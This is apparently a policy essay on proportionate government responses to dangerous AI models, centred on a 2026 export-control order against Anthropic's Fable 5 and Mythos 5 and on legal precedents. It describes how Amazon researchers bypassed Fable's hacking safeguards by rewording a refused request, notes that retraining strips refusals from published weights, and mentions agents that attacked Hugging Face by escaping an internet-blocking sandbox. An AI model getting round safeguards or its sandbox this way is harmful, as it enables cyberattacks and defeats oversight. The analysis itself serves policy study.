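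Classifiers also stop lawful requests by mistake. If a model receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them seek help with an attack, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 lawful ones, or more than 500 lawful requests for each dangerous one. A suspension would stop all 10 million, so the classifier is still far less restrictive. But many of its errors will affect security engineers, whose questions look like an attacker's, and hardly any will affect people asking for recipes.

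**Disabling a capability** can mean removing a tool, such as the model's ability to run code or connect to the internet, or training the model further to try to remove knowledge. Removing a tool is ordinary software engineering and fairly dependable, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet from a system that was supposed to prevent it. The evidence that further training works is much weaker, because researchers have often recovered the knowledge with a small amount of retraining. A regulator that orders a developer to "disable" a capability should say which method it means.

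**Limiting access to vetted users** reduces the number of possible attackers from millions to perhaps a few thousand, and the developer knows who they are. This suits a model that helps people find software flaws, because many of its lawful users are companies that are easy to identify. It works badly for independent researchers and for people in countries where the developer can't check documents. Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades and still open accounts for fraudsters, so some criminals will pass the vetting, and others will steal a vetted user's password.

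These four measures deal mainly with people who misuse a model. If the danger is the model's own behaviour, taking away its tools and monitoring its actions are more promising than vetting its users.

**Suspending deployment** stops nearly all use through the developer's own servers, if the developer obeys. It doesn't stop the use of stolen copies, and it stops internal use only if the order says so. Some attackers will switch to a substitute.

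**Halting training** prevents a model from becoming more capable but does nothing about models that already exist. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 showed that a company can stop some of its training and later resume it. Nobody has measured how much danger the pause removed, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the harm would have come from a model the company hadn't finished. The case for a halt therefore has to rest on an argument about what the next stage of training would produce.

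Attackers adapt, so none of these estimates stays accurate for long. A classifier that stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests in the week of the order may stop 70 per cent a month later, after someone has posted a way around it. It can also improve if the developer studies its failures and retrains it. A regulator that accepts a milder measure should therefore ask for a new test every week or two and keep the power to impose a stricter one.

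#### After the developer publishes the weights

Most of these options are unavailable once a developer publishes a model's weights. People who run the model on their own computers don't have accounts for the developer to block, and nobody vets them. They can leave out the classifier, which is a separate program, and give the model any tools they like. Researchers have also shown that modest further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

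Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is the only measure that stays in place when the weights are copied, although retraining can undo it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to withstand retraining better, but the developer must do this before training the model, so it can't serve as an emergency response.

A developer that plans to publish a model can't satisfy the government by promising a good classifier, because the classifier won't protect anyone once people have downloaded the model. The realistic alternatives to banning publication are delaying it for tests, publishing a less capable version, and first offering the model through the developer's own servers. Each is milder than a ban and keeps the other measures available.

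### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a model might cause $20 billion of harm within the next 45 days. Suspending it for that period would cost $900 million and remove 90 per cent of the risk. A narrow restriction, such as disabling one tool, would cost $45 million and remove 60 per cent.

Let *p* be the probability of the harm during those 45 days if the government does nothing, *H* the size of the harm, *C* the cost of a measure, and *e* the share of the risk that it removes. The expected total loss under a measure is

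*C* + (1 − *e*) × *p* × *H*

The first term is the measure's cost, and the rest is the harm it fails to prevent. For inaction, *C* and *e* are both zero. The best option has the smallest total.

Suspension beats inaction if the harm it prevents is worth more than its cost:

0.90 × *p* × $20 billion > $900 million, so *p* > 5%

The narrow restriction beats inaction at a much lower probability:

0.60 × *p* × $20 billion > $45 million, so *p* > 0.375%

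To compare the two measures, we need only the differences between them. Suspension removes another 30 per cent of the risk and costs another $855 million:

0.30 × *p* × $20 billion > $855 million, so *p* > 14.25%

Below 0.375 per cent the government should do nothing, between 0.375 and 14.25 per cent it should impose the narrow restriction, and above 14.25 per cent it should suspend the model. The totals at a few probabilities look like this:

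| Probability of harm | Inaction | Narrow restriction | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $40 million | $61 million | $904 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $125 million | $920 million |
| 10% | $2,000 million | $845 million | $1,100 million |
| 20% | $4,000 million | $1,645 million | $1,300 million |

A government that compared suspension only with inaction would suspend the model at a probability of 10 per cent and believe that it had saved $900 million, but the narrow restriction would have saved $1,155 million. A court that required an *equally effective* alternative would still uphold the suspension, because the narrow restriction is 60 per cent effective, well below the 90 per cent for suspension.

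The calculation doesn't need an exact probability. If one expert estimates 1 per cent and another 10 per cent, both should choose the narrow restriction. But the calculation has several weak points.

The answer depends heavily on how much of the risk the narrow restriction removes, which nobody knows precisely. If it removes 40 per cent rather than 60, suspension becomes the better choice above 8.55 per cent. If it removes 80 per cent, suspension is better only above 42.75 per cent.

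The 60 per cent figure can also be misleading. A restriction might stop 60 per cent of attackers, nearly all of them amateurs, but have little effect on the few experts who could cause $20 billion of harm. If it removed only 10 per cent of that risk, suspension would be better when the probability of that harm was above roughly 5.3 per cent. The regulator needs to know how well a measure works against the people who could do the most damage, not just its average success rate.

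Money is a poor measure of some of these losses. Comparing a death with a late delivery requires an argument about what a life is worth, and the people who lose from a suspension are often not the ones it protects. The formula is also risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, which would lower the probability at which suspension makes sense.

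Lastly, the comparison assumes that the government picks one measure and keeps it for all 45 days, so it leaves out the option of using one after the other. If the costs are spread evenly, suspension costs $20 million a day and the narrow restriction costs $1 million a day. The government could suspend the model for five days while the developer installs the restriction and someone tests it, then allow the restricted model back for the other 40. That would cost $140 million and give full protection while the regulator knows least about the danger.

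### The asbestos ban

The EPA lost its most important chemicals case partly because it compared a ban only with taking no further action. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the agency to restrict a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but only as far as necessary to protect people adequately, "using the least burdensome requirements".

The EPA started work on asbestos in 1979. After a panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it issued a rule that would ban almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the rule to cost between $450 million and $800 million and to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money.

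In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the EPA's case for its asbestos ban and sent the rule back to the agency. The statute listed possible measures, from a total ban down to steps such as warning labels. The court held that the EPA had to start with the least burdensome measure, work out its costs and benefits, and consider a more burdensome one only if that measure would not give adequate protection. The court accepted that the right choice might leave somewhat more risk than a far more expensive one.

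The EPA had done very little of this. It had considered five versions of a ban, but they differed only in when they would take effect. It had rejected labels and stricter workplace rules without calculating how many lives they would save. It had also refused to compare the ban with workplaces using the best control equipment on sale, which made the ban look more useful than it was. The judges thought that a measure between the existing rules and a total ban might be better than either, and that the EPA had given them no way to find out.

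They also found other faults. The agency had counted lives saved only until 2000, then justified high costs by relying on later lives it had not counted. By its own count, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. It had declined to assess the harm from substitutes, although some likely substitutes were known carcinogens. It had not told the public about one of its main methods of estimating exposure until the hearings were over. The rule might therefore have failed even without the words "least burdensome".

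Part of the EPA's ban seems to have survived. The judges let the agency ban products that "once were, but no longer are" on the market (quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). This didn't protect many people, because nobody was making those products.

The EPA could have done the missing calculations and tried again, but according to Rothschild (2024), it never again sought to use this authority to prohibit a chemical's use after the ruling, and people long considered the statute a dead letter. The judges could fairly ask what any single alternative, such as a warning label, would achieve, but the number of possible alternatives has no natural limit. The agency had already spent ten years on one of the best-studied poisons in the world, so it had little reason to expect more success with a less familiar one.

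Critics differ slightly on where the fault lay. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act*, by the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, blames the EPA's inability to regulate asbestos on the phrase, but also partly on the court's interpretation of it. That seems fair, since a more lenient court could have asked the EPA to examine only two or three serious alternatives. But a legislature can't choose the judges who will interpret its laws, so it should expect them to read strict wording strictly.

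Congress removed the phrase in 2016, which the National Law Review attributes to the asbestos decision. Under *114th Congress Public Law 182*, the EPA must restrict a chemical as far as necessary for it to "no longer" present an unreasonable risk, and must decide whether the risk is unreasonable without considering costs.

The amended law kept proportionality. When the EPA considers a ban that would substantially prevent a particular use, it must consider, as far as practicable, whether a feasible and safer substitute will be available in time. It must give companies a reasonable transition period. It can also exempt a use for a limited time if the use is critical and has no feasible safer alternative, if the rule would significantly disrupt the economy, national security or critical infrastructure, or if the chemical offers a substantial benefit to health, the environment or public safety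 compared with the alternatives. The EPA must therefore still consider whom a restriction would harm, but it no longer has to show that every milder measure would fail. Toxic-Free Future says progress under the amended law has been slow, but credits the law with bans and other restrictions on two solvents, trichloroethylene and methylene chloride.

Congress could easily repeat the original mistake with AI. If it added "least burdensome" to a bill that lists measures from throttling to shutdown, a court might again require the regulator to work through them in order, starting with the mildest. The Secretary would then have to estimate the effect of every measure during an emergency, with far less evidence than the EPA had about asbestos. A safer clause would combine a short list with the WTO's approach. The Secretary would have to consider a few named measures and any others that the developer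 proposes, and explain in writing why each would leave too much risk. A few sentences on each might be enough for the first order, but the Secretary would have to make a fuller comparison before any renewal.

### The TikTok security agreement

The courts that heard TikTok's case demanded much less of the government than the asbestos judges had. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government feared that China could use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans and to manipulate what they saw.

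TikTok argued that the government had a less restrictive option, a national security agreement that the company had spent more than two years negotiating with the executive branch. Under the agreement, a separate American subsidiary would protect users' data, and the software company Oracle would inspect the app's source code. The government could also order a temporary shutdown, which TikTok called a "kill switch", if the company ran code that Oracle hadn't reviewed or broke the rules on protected data.

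The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the Act. The government had objected that, under the agreement, some data would still go to China and ByteDance's executives would still direct the American business. Officials also doubted that they could detect violations. The agreement would have required them to trust ByteDance, which they did not. The judges accepted that the agreement would reduce the risk to some extent, but they left it to the government to judge whether the reduction was enough. TikTok therefore could not win by disputing details such as how quickly Oracle could read the code.

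The kill switch failed because the government could use it only after certain violations, not whenever its own intelligence suggested a danger. If officials couldn't see the violations, they might never be able to use the switch. An AI developer's power to stop a system is likewise of little value as an alternative unless someone can tell when to use it, so a developer who offers a kill switch should also offer the monitoring that would trigger it.

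The judges added that the agreement might not have been the milder measure. It would have involved government officials in the daily running of a major communications platform, which raises its own free-speech problems. A sale would have avoided this. Some restrictions that keep an AI service running may likewise be harsher than suspending it. Having officials read users' conversations for 45 days to look for misuse would keep a chatbot online, but many users would probably prefer a short suspension.

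TikTok and the other challengers suggested several further alternatives, but none succeeded. Requiring TikTok to disclose its practices would not stop secret manipulation. A ban on collecting location and contact data would not cover the other data the app collects. Extending the existing ban on government devices to employees' own phones would not protect their families or teenagers who might later work for the government.

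In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Act under a more lenient standard. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that the Act did not target the content of speech, and relied only on the concern about data. This standard, "intermediate scrutiny", lets the government choose a measure that is not the least restrictive, as long as it is not substantially broader than necessary. The justices therefore did not need to decide whether the agreement would have worked as well as a sale. They gave the government "latitude" to choose between solutions, and noted that the Act was a conditional ban, which TikTok's owner could end by selling.

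But this latitude has a limit. The Supreme Court contrasted TikTok's case with *McCullen v. Coakley*, where it struck down a Massachusetts law keeping people away from abortion clinic entrances. Massachusetts had not considered milder measures that had already worked elsewhere. An AI developer with a valid free-speech claim could try the same argument. If another government had dealt with the same flaw by limiting access to vetted users, and the attacks had stopped, American officials would need to explain why they had not considered that option.

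An American developer would have a better case than TikTok in other respects. The distrust of ByteDance came from China's power over the company, and the Supreme Court emphasised that its decision was narrow for that reason. Congress had passed the Act itself, after years of official concern, and the D.C. Circuit pointed out that Congress, unlike an agency, doesn't have to compile a record to justify its laws. A Secretary who suspends a model after four days would have to give reasons, and would struggle to claim to have considered "scores of drafts" of an alternative. Still, judges tend to defer to predictions about national security whoever makes them, so a developer would be unwise to rely on persuading a court that its safeguards are good enough.

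After the government won, President Trump postponed enforcement of the ban several times while officials negotiated a sale. In September 2025 he signed an order approving a plan that would leave ByteDance with less than 20 per cent of the American business, according to the Jackson School of International Studies at the University of Washington. In the eight months before the order, Americans used the app with neither a sale nor the security agreement in force, and relied on whatever protections TikTok had adopted voluntarily. The government had good reasons to think the agreement inadequate, but during that time the agreement would probably have protected users better than an unenforced ban.

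## Was the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 proportionate?

The Commerce Department kept export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026. It had a respectable case for stopping public access to one of them, Fable 5, for a few days. Its case for cutting off vetted security teams and Anthropic's own foreign engineers for two weeks was much weaker, at least on the public evidence.

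### From the launch to the withdrawal

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a small group of companies under Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released two versions of the same new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had classifiers and other safeguards against hacking, and went on general sale.

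Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way round Fable's safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable refused to review code for security flaws but would find and repair them when the researchers worded the request differently. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a phone call on 11 June. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was talking to White House officials about something else when he mentioned the finding, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models.

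The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter's main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered the company's own foreign employees. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

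After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter, dated 26 June, that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the passage. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable stayed offline. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's accompanying commitments, which include earlier government access to new models, faster warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for government tests.

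Much of the evidence was still secret at that point. Bloomberg had published the first letter, but the public had seen neither Amazon's report nor any technical evaluation by the government.

### Why export law asked for no proportionality finding

Lutnick's first letter was an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company privately that a particular transaction needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can send these letters in addition to its normal practice of publishing a list of the goods and technologies that need a licence.

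Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Suppose BIS learns that a Shanghai laboratory about to receive an American machine works for military intelligence. A letter to the seller stops the shipment without revealing what BIS knows, and the seller loses one customer. A case like that affects little lawful activity, which may help explain why the law doesn't require officials to weigh such effects.

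Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a BIS regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation requires officials to judge the risk, but not to estimate what customers will lose or explain why a milder condition would fail.

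The Act includes a statement of policy that the United States should use export controls only after fully considering their economic impact, and only to the extent necessary. But it doesn't require officials to make a finding on either point before they send a letter, and it exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agencies. In theory, officials can weigh these points later, when the company applies for a licence, and Lutnick explained how to apply. But individual licences, which suit a machine-tool maker with a dozen foreign customers, are unworkable for a chatbot with users all over the world.

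### Does using a model count as an export?

Fable users send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back but never receive the model's weights, so lawyers disagree about whether anything has been exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's authority plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. He thought weights fit export law best, but a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any of its users. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build controlled hacking tools. He found it far from clear that the law covers all remote use of a model.

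The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick named the models rather than any particular kind of answer. It also points out that, since 2016, BIS has held that merely potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Mayer Brown adds three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

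Commerce's best answer is probably that access alone can transfer some of a model's capability through distillation, which means training a new model on a huge number of an existing model's outputs. The Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Experts can laboriously work back from object code to the code that programmers wrote, yet the rules don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

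The letter also went much further than the danger the regulation addresses. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, but the licence requirement applied worldwide, even to a Norwegian schoolteacher. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

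An order can be a proportionate response to a real danger even if its legal basis is doubtful. Just Security suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have had no better option than one-off letters. The FRONTIER Act would largely rule out such letters by making its own procedure exclusive.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government's legal and public explanations differed. According to Freifeld of Reuters, Lutnick warned in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. His warning closely follows the regulation. Bloomberg's reporters found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. The government's public explanation was about Amazon's bypass.

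David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the government's case in a post on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Sacks thought that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious.

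Anthropic's own warnings support him. The company had repeatedly said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept Fable's users from those skills. A credible tester had now got past the safeguards once, and on 12 June nobody in the government could be sure how much further the next person would get. Officials may also have known of more than one bypass, since Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* mentions warnings from companies besides Amazon.

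Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that turned up a few simple, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The company said that the American and British governments, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

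By 30 June Anthropic had compared Fable with other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. These results would be powerful evidence from an independent tester, but Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

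The outside evidence mostly favours Anthropic, but little of it is fully independent. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and concluded that the technique produced the sort of help that defenders need every day. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to the technical staffs involved, told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Nearly 150 security specialists signed his open letter against the order, though signing it doesn't show that they had tested anything.

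Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI said that about the old safeguards, it is the strongest evidence on record against the order, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued it. But this is only Anthropic's account of CAISI's conclusion.

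#### What the bypass could unlock

Anthropic and the government could both be right about Amazon's demonstration and still disagree about the danger, because it showed some of the tasks the bypass unlocks, but not necessarily all of them. Anthropic judged Fable by the tasks in the report, while the government feared that the bypass might unlock more. Mythos could find several flaws and link them into a complete attack without human help, but no one has published evidence that Amazon's technique unlocked that ability.

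Under the earlier formula for attackers who switch models, the harm that a suspension prevents depends heavily on how useful the substitute is compared with Fable. Suppose that 90 per cent of the misuse would move to another model. Suspending Fable would then prevent 10 per cent of the harm if the other model is just as useful for the task, but 91 per cent if the bypass unlocks abilities that make Fable ten times as useful as any substitute.

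Government testers could have started by giving the same tasks to other models and harder ones to Fable. That might have taken a day or two, and certainly more than 90 minutes. They could also have asked Anthropic whether other customers had used the technique. The company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and on 12 June there were only three days of records to search. None of the public accounts mentions such a search.

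Imminence is easier to judge. The bypass was simple and the model was already on sale, so anyone who discovered it could use it immediately. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks believed, the danger was present for as long as Fable stayed online.

#### Fears about foreign access to Mythos

Part of the government's concern predated Fable. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

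According to a Semafor source cited by Tom's Hardware, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this suspicion in their conversations about the bypass, and that it blocks access to its products in China.

A foreign intelligence service with Mythos would probably be more dangerous than an amateur with a partly unlocked Fable, since it has skilled staff and can attack quietly. The evidence may be strong, and keeping it secret may be justified. But officials had worried about the partner list for weeks, so that concern is a poor explanation for a 90-minute deadline. They had already dealt with the most suspicious partner by asking Anthropic to remove it.

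### How a rule about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. The rule generally exempts permanent residents, so Anthropic would have needed to know its users' immigration status as well as their location. It said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

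Checking its own customers wouldn't have been enough for Anthropic to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that companies build models into their own tools, which send requests automatically. Anthropic might see only a request from a software firm in Texas when the person using the tool is a Brazilian engineer. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, switching off both models was the cautious choice.

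The government should have expected this, and perhaps it did. Officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and a rule about foreigners gave them a way to compel the withdrawal under existing law. So it makes sense to treat the order as a suspension and to count American users' losses too. The settlement also suggests that nationality wasn't the main problem with Fable. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic's changes dealt with access by foreign nationals, and the model came back for users worldwide.

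#### Who lost what

Most of Fable's users probably lost little. The model had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure doesn't show how many relied on it.

Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that one customer, Legion LegalTech, called Fable integral to building and running its platform and claimed that every day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. That is a striking claim about a three-day-old model, though a small company might have planned a product around the launch.

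The Mythos partners, which included organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, had more at stake. They lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Axios reported that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that these organisations would otherwise have found, so the size of the loss is unknown. Security experts also worried that if the government punished a developer because its model could find flaws, other developers might remove an ability that defenders use.

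Anthropic's foreign employees had to stop working with the models as well. Rozenshtein had warned that a control of this kind could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. It's hard to see how excluding employees helped against the bypass, since the people who might misuse it were outsiders. It might have reduced the risk of an employee leak, but the government gave no sign of suspecting Anthropic's staff.

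### Were milder measures available on 12 June?

| Measure | Available on 12 June? | Danger it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt Anthropic's foreign staff | Yes, with one more sentence in the letter | A leak by an employee |
| Let partners that the government trusted keep Mythos 5 | Yes | Misuse or a leak by a partner |
| Offer Fable 5 only to vetted partners | Probably, through Glasswing | The same, with far fewer users than before |
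| Suspend Fable 5 for a week, with written conditions for its return | Yes | None through Anthropic's servers during that week |
| Send all of Fable's coding requests to an older model | Unclear | Bypasses that don't look like coding |
| Block the technique with a new classifier | No, Anthropic built it during the suspension | Other bypasses |

Partner-only access to Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a less restrictive measure. Access was already limited to partners on 12 June, and two weeks later Lutnick restored it for a list of organisations, including their foreign staff, saying that appropriate safeguards were now in place. The safeguards may have improved in ways the public doesn't know about, and officials had some reason to distrust a list that Anthropic had lengthened. But they could have used the first letter to name the partners they did trust, most obviously the programme's original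 12 American companies.

Partner-only access would still have taken Fable away from the public. The government got a similar restriction from OpenAI that same month without an order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, accepted extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hadn't launched the model, so no public users lost access. OpenAI may also have been more willing to agree after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

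The classifier is harder to assess. Anthropic says that it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Moussouris had said that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Both seem partly right, because Anthropic stopped this particular technique but programmers now get more refusals.

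The classifier didn't exist on 12 June, and it probably wouldn't have existed by the end of the month without government pressure, because Anthropic maintained throughout that the bypass was no reason to withdraw the model. This is a good argument against anyone who cites the classifier as proof that a suspension was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that so much pressure was needed. Officials could have demanded a fix within four days and threatened to suspend Fable if Anthropic missed the deadline. If four days was too long to leave a simple bypass open, as officials might reply, they could have suspended Fable alone and told Anthropic in writing what it had to do to bring the model back.

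The licence requirement ran "until further notice", and officials gave no public criteria for lifting it. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no current model can meet that standard, so enforcing it would have kept Fable offline indefinitely, though the government eventually accepted much less.

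### What officials could know at the time

Several facts emerged too late to count for or against the decision of 12 June. Officials didn't yet have Anthropic's comparison of eight models or CAISI's reported verdict. Neither the success of the classifier nor the decision to lift the controls proves that the order was necessary or that it was a mistake. The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't prove that the government was right in June either, since it involved another company's models and a different kind of failure.

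On the day of the order, officials had Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos, its refusal to withdraw Fable, and a report from a credible company that knew the model well. They also had Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same things, a claim they could have tested. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. If so, officials already knew something about Fable from their own tests.

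With that information, taking Fable offline for several days while someone checked Amazon's findings would have been reasonable. Keeping it offline longer needed a stronger justification, because officials and Anthropic's engineers were meeting almost daily and could settle the technical questions. By 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, and Fable stayed offline for two more weeks. The government may have had evidence that justified this, but it hasn't published any.

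Proportionality also requires a legitimate aim, and some critics suspected retaliation. Anthropic was already in court over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. An unnamed source complained to Axios that Anthropic had picked a "radical Democrat", meaning Moussouris, to review Amazon's findings. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and lifting the controls after 18 days fits a safety concern better than retaliation. Officials may have had both motives, and the public record doesn't show which one prevailed.

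Members of Congress and a court both took up the order while it was in force. On 18 June four House members, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the lead sponsors of the two bills that followed in July, sent Lutnick 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations and asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would lead the department to rescind the requirement. An official who had made a proportionality finding on 12 June would already have had most of those answers.

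Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises its claim that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that a model's answers are informational materials that the government may not restrict. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop. Unless the court decides the case anyway, BIS can send a similar letter to another developer without knowing whether using a model counts as an export.

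## What happened when a statute required less intrusive measures to be considered?

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain under two statutes. Each required a written finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The department made this finding in one sentence that repeated the words of the statute and gave no reasons. A federal judge in California held that this was not enough under one statute. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other.

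### From a contract dispute to a designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude could do either safely. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed.

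On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

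Anthropic received the two formal letters, dated 3 March, on 4 March. One cited 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the other 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until 19 March.

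The measures differed in scope. Trump's order covered the whole federal government, and Hegseth's announcement covered defence contractors' business with Anthropic, including civilian work. The two designations applied only to the department's supply chain. The government's lawyer later agreed that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm.

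### What the two statutes require

Congress enacted the older power, now section 3252, because it feared that someone might plant faulty or malicious parts in military computer systems. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert the system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that:

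- the exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing the risk;
- less intrusive measures are not reasonably available to reduce it.

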